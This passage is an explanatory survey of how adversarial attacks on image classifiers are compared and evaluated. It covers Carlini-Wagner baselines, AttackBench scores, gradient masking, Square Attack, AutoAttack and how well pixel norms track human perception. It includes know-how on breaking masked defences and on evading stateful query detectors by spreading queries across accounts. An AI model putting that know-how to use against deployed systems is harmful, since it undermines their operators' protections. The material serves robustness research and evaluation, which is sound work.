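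A further test used networks with and without adversarial training. For each image, the paper took the smallest change found by Carlini-Wagner, DDN or DeepFool:

| | Carlini-Wagner alone | DDN alone | Smallest of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.396 | 1.424 | 1.378 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.081 | 1.844 | 1.692 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.128 |
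| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.691 | 0.673 | 0.660 |

The adversarially trained networks in this table are public ones from Madry and colleagues, who developed a widely used form of adversarial training. Carlini-Wagner's average distortion was 1% above the combined result of the three attacks on the ordinary MNIST network, about 5% above it on both CIFAR-10 networks, and 23% above it on the adversarially trained MNIST network. That last gap makes the defence look stronger when it is tested with Carlini-Wagner alone. With a distortion limit of 1.5, the network classified 73.0% of images correctly under Carlini-Wagner and 67.3% under the three attacks together. The true gaps may be larger, because all three attacks can miss the minimum distortion.

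Pintor and colleagues strengthened older attacks by tuning them for each image. They ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points, and allowed at least 1,000 forward passes per run. FMN did about as well as the best existing attacks in L2, and clearly better in L0, L1 and L∞.

### What AttackBench measured

The comparisons above come from people testing their own new attacks. *AttackBench* is broader, though its team includes developers of DDN, FMN and ALMA. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. The code came from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors. Each attack was limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark kept the smallest successful change found at any point in the run, even if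 the program returned a worse one.

To score the attacks, the benchmark first takes the smallest change that any of them found for each image. These changes form a "best" attack, and $\epsilon_0$ is the distortion at which it has fooled the model on every image. The benchmark then plots robust accuracy against the distortion limit for each attack $a$, and measures the area $A_a$ under the curve from 0 to $\epsilon_0$. A stronger attack has a smaller area. The optimality score is

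$$\text{optimality}(a) = \frac{\rho_0\,\epsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho_0\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the model's accuracy on unchanged images. If an attack never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$, its area is $\rho_0\epsilon_0$ and it scores 0%. If it matches the best result on every image, it scores 100%.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the attacks need these distortions:

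| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all attacks | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.65 |

Here $\epsilon_0$ is 1.0 and $\rho_0$ is 1. The area is the average distortion, with anything above 1.0 counted as 1.0, so attack A scores

$$\frac{1 - 0.65}{1 - 0.55} \approx 78\%$$

Its average distortion is 0.75, which is 36% above the best average of 0.55.

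In this example, an attack that needed 10% more distortion on every image would score 93%, so a score of 96% doesn't mean that an attack needs 4% more distortion. If the fourth image had a best distortion of 5.0 instead of 1.0, the same attack would score 99%, because one very robust image enlarges both areas in the formula. The scores work best for comparing attacks on the same model.

### One attack in five libraries

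AttackBench tested five implementations of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. The table shows their optimality scores on an undefended CIFAR-10 model and on one with a form of adversarial training meant to resist unfamiliar attacks. The last column is the average of the published scores for all five CIFAR-10 models:

| Implementation | Undefended model | Robust model | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
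| Adversarial Library | 96.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Foolbox | 95.8% | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 95.2% | 78.3% |
| ART | 84.8% | 88.6% | 69.4% |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3% | 44.8% | 64.8% |
| DDN (Foolbox), for comparison | 98.0% | 97.9% | 92.9% |

On the undefended model, three of the five Carlini-Wagner implementations came within about three points of DDN. On the robust model, only CleverHans did. Scores differed between libraries by up to 31 points on the undefended model and 50 on the robust one, far more than the difference between DDN and the best Carlini-Wagner implementation. On a third model, which had a certified defence, all five implementations scored between 44.0% and 60.3%, while DDN scored 88.7%.

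DDN had the highest L2 score overall. It ranked first on ImageNet and tied at 92.9% on CIFAR-10 with APGD, a fixed-budget attack that adjusts its own step size.

The number of passes explains some of the spread between libraries. On the undefended model, the TorchAttacks version stopped after an average of 402 of its 2,000 passes. AttackBench also found code that calculates the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step instead of one, so fewer steps fit within the budget. That fits the counts for ART, which used 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes.

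Some versions also failed to find any adversarial example for many images. On a model adversarially trained with extra generated images, ART's version fooled the classifier on 61.2% of images and TorchAttacks' on 72.9%, even with no limit on distortion. Carlini and Wagner had reported success on every image, though on different networks and with much longer runs.

The budget put Carlini-Wagner at a particular disadvantage. Most implementations run up to 10,000 steps for each value of $c$, so AttackBench shortened both the search and the descents to fit within 2,000 passes. In the DDN paper, the full attack used an average of 36,009 gradients on CIFAR-10, about 36 times as many as AttackBench's budget allows, and needed only 4% more distortion than DDN. The AttackBench scores fairly measure what the attack achieves with moderate computation, but probably underestimate the full version.

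However, the scores may overstate every attack's performance, because the true minimum could be lower than the "best" result. No attack reached 100% overall, so even the highest-scoring attacks missed smaller changes that others found. ALMA, for example, tied for first on the undefended model with 98.9% but scored only 62.5% on the robust model in the table.

AttackBench also found that nearly all of the best attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the size of the step, and that none uses a fixed step size. Only a few use Adam or momentum. The released Carlini-Wagner program, by contrast, uses Adam with a fixed learning rate.

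### The L∞ version scores much lower

For L∞, AttackBench tested two implementations of Carlini-Wagner, and both averaged about 62 to 63% across the CIFAR-10 models, compared with 97.5% for APGD. On the undefended model, the Adversarial Library version of Carlini-Wagner scored 61.0% and ART's scored 42.3%.

On the robust model, the Adversarial Library version scored 0.6%, although it succeeded on every image. Almost all its changes must have been larger than $\epsilon_0$, the largest distortion that the best result needed for any image. ART's version scored 61.7%, slightly below the 62.1% of the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step from the original image at each distortion limit.

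Carlini and Wagner's own comparison had already shown a much smaller lead in L∞ than in L2. Given that result and these scores, the L∞ version is not a reliable limit for black-box attacks, at least in the implementations people can download. An L∞ attack may look impressive against it only because the baseline is poor.

### The 2026 ensembles leave it out

In their July 2026 study of attack frontiers, Scionis and colleagues no longer used Carlini-Wagner to find the smallest L2 changes. They used DDN, FMN, ALMA, two related methods called PDGD and PDPGD, and a version of APGD adapted to search directly for the smallest change. They also ran these attacks from random starting points and towards specific wrong labels.

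Running the whole pool takes many queries, so they looked for a combination that needs fewer. They started with no attacks and repeatedly added the option that raised the optimality score most per extra query, counting both forward and backward passes as queries. They chose the combinations on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model.

With 4,000 queries per image, the L2 ensemble uses 1,000 for ALMA, 1,400 for PDGD and 1,600 for the adapted APGD. It doesn't include DDN, the L2 leader in AttackBench, presumably because the other attacks find most of the changes that DDN finds.

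Scionis and colleagues compared this ensemble with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for measuring robust accuracy. The ensemble's optimality score matched or beat AutoAttack's on 12 of the 13 held-out models, with an average of 98.8% against about 97.1%. On the remaining model, the ensemble scored 99.86% and AutoAttack 99.99%. At its usual distortion limit, AutoAttack averaged up to 7,006 queries per image, depending on the model.

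The optimality scores somewhat favour the ensemble, because its attacks come from the same pool that supplies the best result it is compared with. Scionis and colleagues also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten distortion limits per model. A direct comparison of robust accuracy avoids both problems. At AutoAttack's usual L2 limits, the 4,000-query ensemble reduced robust accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did on all 13 models. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model that classified 20.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 16.8% under the ensemble. With 12,000 queries, the ensemble reduced this to 15.5%.

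Carlini-Wagner might still improve such a pool. On the adversarially trained MNIST network in the DDN paper, DDN's average distortion was 1.844, and adding Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool reduced it to 1.692. DeepFool alone averaged 4.96, so Carlini-Wagner probably supplied most of the improvement. But the paper used the full version of Carlini-Wagner, which would use several times the ensemble's entire query budget.

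### What an unspecified baseline is worth

A table that lists only "C&W" leaves out most of what determines the reported distortion. The three versions of C&W in the DDN paper averaged L2 distortions of 0.469, 0.986 and 1.581 on the same ImageNet network and the same images. A black-box attack that averaged 1.2 on those images would need 2.6 times as much distortion as the first version, 22% more than the second and 24% less than the third. The same black-box attack could therefore look weak, nearly optimal or better than a white-box attack, depending on which version a paper ran.

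A paper's Carlini-Wagner result is an upper bound on the minimum distortion even if the paper leaves out the implementation, the number of steps or the search for $c$. A black-box attack that needs much more distortion on the same images is therefore far from the best possible attack. If the black-box attack matches or beats the Carlini-Wagner result, the baseline may have been poor, so the comparison is little evidence of how much the attack could still improve.

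Reporting that the attack used default settings isn't enough either, because defaults differ between libraries and may not suit the model. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) argue that default settings and fixed loss functions often make models look more robust than they are. They tried different loss functions and optimisers for the FMN attack, and used an automatic search to choose its step sizes and other settings for each model. On 12 robust models, the tuned attack found smaller changes than the attacks they compared it with.

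Researchers can make their baseline much more informative with modest extra computation by also running a newer attack and keeping the smaller change for each image. In the DDN paper, 1,000 steps of DDN found smaller changes on average than the full Carlini-Wagner attack and took about 1.6 hours for 1,000 ImageNet images, less than a twentieth of the time.

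## When a black-box attack beats the white-box one

A black-box attack may beat Carlini-Wagner because someone ran Carlini-Wagner for too few steps or with poor settings. Another possible cause is gradient masking, where the classifier has adversarial examples close to the original image but its gradients don't lead to them. An attack that follows the gradient then does badly however long it runs, while one that compares the classifier's outputs at different points may still succeed.

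### A staircase with no slope

Take an image with a single pixel, whose value is 0.32, and let the margin be

$$m(x) = 5 - 10x$$

The label changes once the margin is zero or less, so the boundary is at 0.5 and the minimum distortion is 0.18. The slope is −10 everywhere, so a gradient attack brightens the pixel.

Suppose the defender rounds the margin up to a whole number. The rounded margin is 2 for pixel values from 0.3 up to 0.4, then drops to 1, and drops to 0 at 0.5. The label still changes in the same place, so the classifier is no more robust than before. But the slope is now zero everywhere except at the edges of the steps, where it is undefined.

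Carlini-Wagner minimises the squared distortion plus $c$ times the margin. At 0.32 the distortion is zero, so the slope of its square is zero. The slope of the margin is also zero, and a larger $c$ doesn't change that. The attack therefore stays at 0.32 for every value of $c$ and reports a failure.

A label-only attack can start from a white pixel, which has the wrong label, and repeatedly halve the interval between a pixel value with the original label and one with the wrong label. It queries 0.66, 0.49, 0.575, 0.5325, 0.51125 and 0.500625. Only 0.49 keeps the original label, so after six queries the distortion is 0.1806, almost exactly the minimum.

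An attack that estimates the slope from scores has to place its queries far enough apart to return different margins. ZOO places them 0.0001 on either side of the current value. Both return a margin of 2 here, so ZOO measures a slope of zero and gets stuck too. Queries 0.1 on either side return margins of 3 at 0.22 and 1 at 0.42, which give a slope of (1 − 3)/0.2 = −10, the same as before the rounding.

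In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe a version in which the rounding steps are extremely fine. Every gradient is zero or undefined, but estimates from queries still work because even close queries are many steps apart. They add that an attacker with the weights could remove the rounding. Removing it in the example above would restore the slope of −10, and a gradient attack would go straight to the boundary.

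### How a model loses its useful gradients

Some published defences use step functions. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so changing a pixel from one to the other has no effect on the network. Other defences first compress each image as a JPEG, which also involves rounding.

Randomness can make a gradient misleading. One defence resizes each photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and adds a random border before classifying it, so the gradient for one random choice may be a poor guide for the next. In defences that run a network repeatedly, each time on its own previous output, the gradient can shrink almost to zero or become extremely large.

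Defensive distillation can saturate a network's outputs, so that probabilities round to exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same problem in a CIFAR-10 network from 2019, where nearly every gradient entry was zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant made projected gradient descent far more effective. Another defence applied $\log(\exp(y))$, which mathematically equals $y$ but makes the computed gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues broke that defence by removing the function.

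*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "obfuscated gradients" only for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Masking can also develop unintentionally during training.

### Why evaluators treat a black-box win as a warning

Access to a model's weights can't put an attacker at a disadvantage. If a black-box attack finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses under the same limit, the gradient attack didn't make full use of that access. Carlini and colleagues call such a result "strong evidence for gradient masking". They ask evaluators to run at least one gradient-free attack and one label-only attack on any new defence. If these succeed on images where the gradient attack failed, evaluators should check what those images have in common and why it failed on them.

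The result is much weaker evidence that the black-box method is good, because even a poor attack can beat one that stands still.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list other symptoms of masking. A single large step may do better than many small ones, or random sampling may find adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. The gradient attack may also fail even with no limit on distortion, when an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. They warn that masking may occur without any of these signs.

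Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of advice into six automatic checks:

| What goes wrong | How to detect it | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Compute it on a few images | Replace the faulty step with a smooth one when computing gradients |
| The gradient is too noisy to follow | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, within a distance of 0.001 | Average over many random draws |
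| The program returns its last image although an earlier one was adversarial | Look through all the images it tried | Keep the best one |
| The attack stops too early | The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model | Test the result on both | Attack the full defence |
| The search gets trapped | It fails even with no limit on distortion | Change the loss function |

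Only the first two checks look for masking directly. The others can catch a badly run attack, so a black-box win by itself doesn't prove that the model masks its gradients. The third fault was in the standard versions of projected gradient descent in four popular libraries, but the released Carlini-Wagner program doesn't have it.

Pintor and colleagues tried the checks on seven defences, most of which other researchers had already shown to be badly tested. Robust accuracy was 32% to 95% under the original attacks and fell to between 0% and 9% after the repairs, on 100 images per defence. None of the checks flagged a problem on an ordinary network or on an adversarially trained one with a robust accuracy of 48%. Pintor and colleagues caution that a defence can pass every check and still fail against a stronger attack.

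Black-box attacks can also miss a model's weaknesses. In *Output Randomization* (2021), Park, Khan and colleagues cut ZOO's success rate to 0% by adding random noise to the probabilities a model returns, which hides the tiny differences that ZOO measures. An attacker with the weights can bypass the noise, so ZOO's failure isn't evidence that the model is robust. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that randomised models were the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks.

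### Seven of nine defences at one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that had been claimed, without formal proof, to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks adapted to each defence broke six of those seven completely and the other partially. The claims for the remaining two, adversarial training and a variant of it, held up.

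The adapted attacks mostly used two techniques. When a defence contains non-differentiable steps, the attack runs the full defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation for those steps when it computes the gradient. If a filter barely changes the image, the gradient computation can ignore it. When a defence is random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws, so that each update to the image works for most of them.

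| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations (the best of five) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "cleans" images with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The designers of random resizing had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible.

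In the designers' own tests of thermometer encoding, their white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but a transfer attack from another adversarially trained network cut it to 67%. Transfer attacks are usually weak, so this result was a sign that the white-box attack was much weaker than it should have been. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced each step of the encoding with a ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner think this happened because the network had trained against the weaker attack.

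### A label-only attack on an MNIST network

The MNIST network that Madry and colleagues trained to resist L∞ changes is a less obvious case, because nobody designed it to hide its gradients. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked it in L2 and compared it with an ordinary network. These are the median distortions:

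| Attack | Ordinary network | Madry's network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, exact gradients | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| DeepFool, gradients estimated from scores | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Iterative gradient attack, exact gradients | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Iterative gradient attack, gradients estimated from scores | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Boundary Attack (labels only) | 1.2 | 1.4 |

On the ordinary network, all the attacks did about equally well. On Madry's network, the Boundary Attack needed less than a third as much distortion as the best attack that used exact gradients. Estimated gradients also worked better than exact ones, which makes sense if the exact gradient describes only a tiny neighbourhood and the estimates cover a wider one, as in the staircase.

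DeepFool's median distance of 9.0 is very poor. According to Carlini and colleagues, the median distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar picture of a different digit is less than 9, so an attacker could do at least as well by replacing each digit with that picture.

Madry and colleagues reported a median L2 distortion above 5 for their network. Schott and colleagues point out that without the Boundary Attack, the network would have looked more robust than it is.

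Schott and colleagues found that Madry's released MNIST network kept 37% accuracy under the Boundary Attack at a distortion limit of 1.5. They didn't run Carlini-Wagner. In the DDN paper, the full version of that attack left the same network with 73.0% accuracy at the same limit. The two studies may have used different images, but a gap of 36 points is too large to dismiss easily. It is better evidence of a black-box attack beating Carlini-Wagner than Sign-OPT's result on CIFAR-10, where the baseline was suspiciously weak.

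### Square Attack

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, reads confidence scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. The L∞ version works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which moves its pixels up or down by the full limit $\epsilon$.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, move all its pixels to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ from the original.
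3. Query the model. Keep the square if it reduces the lead of the correct class, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

The L2 version can't change one region independently of the rest, because the squares of all the changes count toward one budget. It therefore removes the change from one window and uses the freed distortion in another.

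Large jumps make the attack hard to trap on a flat step. In the staircase example, a jump from 0.32 to 0.42 lowers the margin from 2 to 1, so the attack would keep it. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested Madry's MNIST network in L2, with up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows robust accuracy:

| L2 limit | Projected gradient descent, one run | Projected gradient descent, 100 restarts | Square Attack, one run |
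|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

Other black-box attacks did much worse. At a limit of 2.5, one that estimates gradients left 32.4% and another left 94.9%, so avoiding the exact gradient isn't enough.

On some models, the white-box attack needs only more restarts to overtake the black-box one. On MNIST, a single run of projected gradient descent reduced the accuracy of one defence, clean logit pairing, to 62.4%, while Square Attack reduced it to 6.1% in one run of at most 20,000 queries. With 10,000 restarts, projected gradient descent reduced it to 4.1%, but this took much more computation than Square Attack.

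### Why AutoAttack includes a black-box attack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that people could run on any defence without choosing settings. It counts an image as misclassified if any of these attacks succeeds:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a loss based on logits, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, a gradient-based minimum-distortion attack, aimed at the same nine labels.
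- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The loss based on logits divides the gap between the correct class and its strongest competitor by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

This is the untargeted form, where $y$ is the correct class. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a DLR loss of −0.67, and so do logits of 400, 200 and 100. The gap used by Carlini-Wagner grows from 2 to 200, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme scaling could in principle mask the gradient of the Carlini-Wagner loss too. In their fixed-budget L∞ tests, replacing DLR with the Carlini-Wagner loss raised robust accuracy by as much as 21 points on one model and never lowered it by more than 5.

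Square Attack is there because it can succeed where every gradient fails. These are robust accuracies for four networks, with an L∞ limit of about 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST:

| | k-winners network (CIFAR-10) | Saturated outputs (CIFAR-10) | Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Adversarial training (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.28% | 81.30% | 87.14% | 98.53% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% | 79.67% | 44.75% | 90.57% |
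| APGD, logits | 32.34% | 41.16% | 44.28% | 90.57% |
| FAB | 79.28% | 40.73% | 44.75% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% | 47.99% | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| All four together | 18.50% | 40.22% | 44.04% | 88.50% |

On the network with saturated outputs, Square Attack beats the cross-entropy attack by 32 points but loses to both attacks that use logits. An evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack would see a large black-box win, but changing the loss function would reverse it.

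On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack comes last, as expected. On MNIST, Square Attack came first or tied for first on all nine networks that Croce and Hein tested, though usually by only a few points. Part of that lead comes from the short white-box runs. For the MNIST network in the table, Andriushchenko and colleagues report a best published white-box result of 88.13%, slightly better than the 88.25% they reached with 50 restarts of Square Attack. On another MNIST network, however, Square Attack did better, reaching 92.58% against 93.33% for the best white-box attack at the time.

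RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, flags a model's evaluation as potentially flawed if robust accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient attacks.

An attack ensemble may not need a black-box attack when the model doesn't mask its gradients. The L2 ensemble of Scionis and colleagues contains only gradient attacks, and it lowered robust accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack.

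### Repairing the white-box attack

The k-winners network in the table is a defence that deliberately masks gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs, in one version the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs survive, so the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the scores along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden drops and rises.

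The designers reported 50.0% accuracy for their adversarially trained version. Gradient attacks are usually stronger than black-box ones, but Tramèr and colleagues say the designers assumed this is always true. The designers tested transfer attacks, but this assumption led them to skip attacks that query the model directly, which would have exposed the problem.

Tramèr and colleagues repaired the white-box attack by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image at each of 100 steps. This smoothed out the flat stretches and jumps, and the average pointed towards the boundary. The repaired attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, compared with 20.44% for Square Attack under almost the same limit, though the two tests may have used different trained copies of the model.

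The repaired white-box attack is again stronger than Square Attack, but only an attacker with enough compute can run it. It computes two million gradients per image, while Square Attack makes at most 5,000 queries. With equal compute, Square Attack might still be the better choice.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, although nearly all the designers had tried adapted attacks of their own. No single strategy worked on every defence, and they conclude that adapting attacks can't be automated. The strength of a white-box attack therefore depends partly on who adapts it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a "persistent cycle" of new defences and adapted attacks that break them. It lists adversarial training as an exception but notes that protection against one kind of change doesn't carry over to others, which fits Madry's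 MNIST network.

### If every failure can be repaired

One objection to these repairs is that they leave a limit no result can break, which seems to explain nothing. Whenever a black-box attack beats the white-box one, evaluators blame the white-box attack, improve it and declare that the limit holds again.

No experiment could refute the general claim that the best white-box attack is at least as good as the best black-box one, and the claim doesn't predict the distortion for any image. It still helps evaluators interpret results, because when a black-box attack beats the white-box attack they tested, they know that a better white-box attack exists.

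The claim that Carlini-Wagner sets an upper bound on black-box attacks can be refuted, and the results on Madry's MNIST network are strong evidence against it for that network. Improving Carlini-Wagner afterwards doesn't change this, because the improved version is a different attack. The claim that the improved version sets the bound is a new one, which later black-box results could also refute.

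One can also test whether masking caused a particular win by running a gradient attack that gets around it. If masking was the cause, that attack should outperform the black-box attack, as happened with the k-winners network. On Madry's network in L2, no gradient attack in these studies matches the black-box attack. The better results with estimated gradients suggest masking, but none of these studies confirmed it with such an attack. Until someone does, a black-box attack is the best reference for that network.

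## What an L2 comparison does not measure

A ranking by L2 distortion may not hold under another measure. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing each by 1/255, a single brightness level, gives an L2 distortion of $\sqrt{3072}/255 \approx 0.217$. Changing one value by 0.217 gives the same L2 distortion but an L∞ distortion about 55 times larger.

If the single value moves by 0.20 instead, this change is the smaller of the two in L2 but still 51 times larger in L∞, far above the usual limit of about 0.031. A black-box attack that spreads its changes thinly can therefore have a larger L2 distance than Carlini-Wagner and a smaller L∞ distance on the same image. Switching to the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner doesn't solve this, because that version scores only 62 to 63% on average in AttackBench.

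### What people notice

Attacks usually keep the norm small so that people won't notice the change. Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work suggesting that such norms approximate human perception reasonably well, but they wrote that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity" and left the search for a better one to others.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested the assumption on 42 people. Each participant saw a photograph and strengthened a change to it step by step until the difference was just noticeable. These are some of the medians, converted to L2 distortion on the [0,1] scale:

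| Photograph and change | Noticed at |
|---|---|
| Macaw, noise from projected gradient descent | 4.1 |
| Macaw, every value moved equally towards mid-grey | 17.3 |
| Cat, 288 red values around the eyes | 2.5 |
| Cat, 288 red values scattered at random | 4.1 |

The two results for the cat are evidence against using any $L_p$ norm, not only L2, to measure how noticeable a change is. Both changes alter 288 values by equal amounts, so at equal strength every $L_p$ norm gives them the same size. But people noticed the change around the eyes at 37 brightness levels and the scattered one only at 62.

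These photographs were the size of an Inception v3 input, which allows a rough comparison with the attacks on that network. ZOO's L2 distortion averaged 1.199 and Carlini-Wagner's averaged 0.373. Both are well below every threshold in the table, so the threefold gap between them may make no visible difference. Participants could also go back to the original photograph, which a real viewer often can't. However, they didn't look at images from either attack, and a change with a different pattern could be easier to see.

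In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) asked 18 people to rate how visible the changes were in 360 images from six gradient attacks, including Carlini-Wagner. The rank correlation with these ratings, where 1 means a perfect match, was 0.958 for L2 and 0.645 for L∞. Of fifteen specialised measures of image fidelity, only one ranked the images better than L2. Fezza and colleagues still conclude that $L_p$ norms are unsuitable, but their figures support that conclusion much more strongly for L∞ than for L2.

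The two studies are compatible. Sen and colleagues deliberately compared very different kinds of change, while the images from gradient attacks probably had more in common. The ratings also ranged from invisible changes to very annoying ones, and ranking images across such a wide range is easier than separating two that both look almost perfect. L2 therefore seems a reasonable guide to large differences in visibility between similar attacks, but a poor one for comparing fine noise with, say, a coloured square.

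L2 distance is a poor measure of how noticeable some simple changes are. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, a 2022 critique, notes that a slight shift or rotation can produce a large distance in L2 and other Lp norms, though people hardly notice it. Images of different digits can also be close together. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows an MNIST 7 and 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2. Brightening every pixel of a digit by 0.12, capped at the maximum pixel value, can produce a slightly larger distance and leave the digit easy to read.

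A shared L∞ limit doesn't make attacks equally visible either. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, a 2026 paper on models that combine vision and language, ten people each saw 40 images from four attacks, all with a limit of 16 brightness levels, and had to pick the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Since everyone had to choose half the images, these figures show only which attacks were more visible than others.

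Some recent papers report visibility separately. A common measure is LPIPS, which compares a neural network's representations of two images and is lower when they are more similar. In *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, the average LPIPS score rises from 0.09 to 0.40 as the L∞ limit increases from 8 to 32 brightness levels. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an LPIPS score of 0.067 at a limit of 8 levels, compared with 0.006 for resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop. It does not claim that the changes are invisible. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) also measures perception separately, because spreading a change over more of the image doesn't by itself make it less noticeable.

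Alternatives to pixel norms also have weaknesses. Sen and colleagues tried a distance based on the last hidden layer of Inception v3, and it matched people's judgements no better than the norms did.

### A low average or a high success rate

Even if everyone agrees on L2, the best attack depends on how they summarise the distances. Suppose two attacks need these distortions on five images:

| | Distortions | Average | Success at a limit of 0.5 | Success at a limit of 1.0 |
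|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.70 | 0% | 100% |
| Attack B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 3.2 | 0.90 | 80% | 80% |

Attack A has the lower average, but it never succeeds within a limit of 0.5. Attack B succeeds on four images out of five at that limit and has the lower median, 0.4 against 0.7, but one large perturbation raises its average. At a limit of 1.0, attack A succeeds more often. If attack A were Carlini-Wagner and attack B a black-box attack, a paper could truthfully report either that the black-box attack was worse on average or that it was far more successful at a limit of 0.5.

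Curves like AttackBench's, which cover every distortion limit, avoid this choice.

### Costs that distortion leaves out

Two attacks can return the same image, and so the same L2 distance, after sending very different numbers of queries to the target model. Carlini-Wagner runs on the attacker's own copy of the model and needn't send the target anything until the final image is ready. ZOO could use 384,000 queries on one photograph, and the target's operator can charge for them, limit them or look for a pattern in them.

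The last of these is the idea behind stateful detection. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed that the defender keep a history of past queries and look for sequences that seem designed to produce an adversarial example. Label-only attacks are especially exposed because they often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026).

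Checking only for similar queries causes false alarms, for example when a security camera sends a series of nearly identical frames. Lee and colleagues therefore also check how the model's scores change over time. An attack chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores follow a pattern that the researchers don't expect from ordinary camera frames. The defender can see these scores even if the service returns only labels.

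The detector caught up to 100% of the query sequences from four black-box attacks, including the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Square Attack, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%. The best earlier detectors in the comparison caught 97%, with a false-alarm rate of 42%. But even 6% could be too high for a busy service. If one sequence in 10,000 is an attack, there would be about 600 false alarms for every real attack. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts or try to disguise them, so detection makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

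Rounding pixel values to whole brightness levels can also change which attack looks better. Suppose two attacks on a CIFAR-10 image have L2 distortions of 0.10 and 0.13, and both spread the change evenly over all 3,072 values. The first moves each value by 0.46 of a brightness level, so saving the image to an ordinary file restores the original. The second moves each value by 0.60 of a level, which rounds up to a full level and raises the distortion to 0.217. Real attacks don't spread their changes so evenly, but many of the published averages for CIFAR-10 are in this range.

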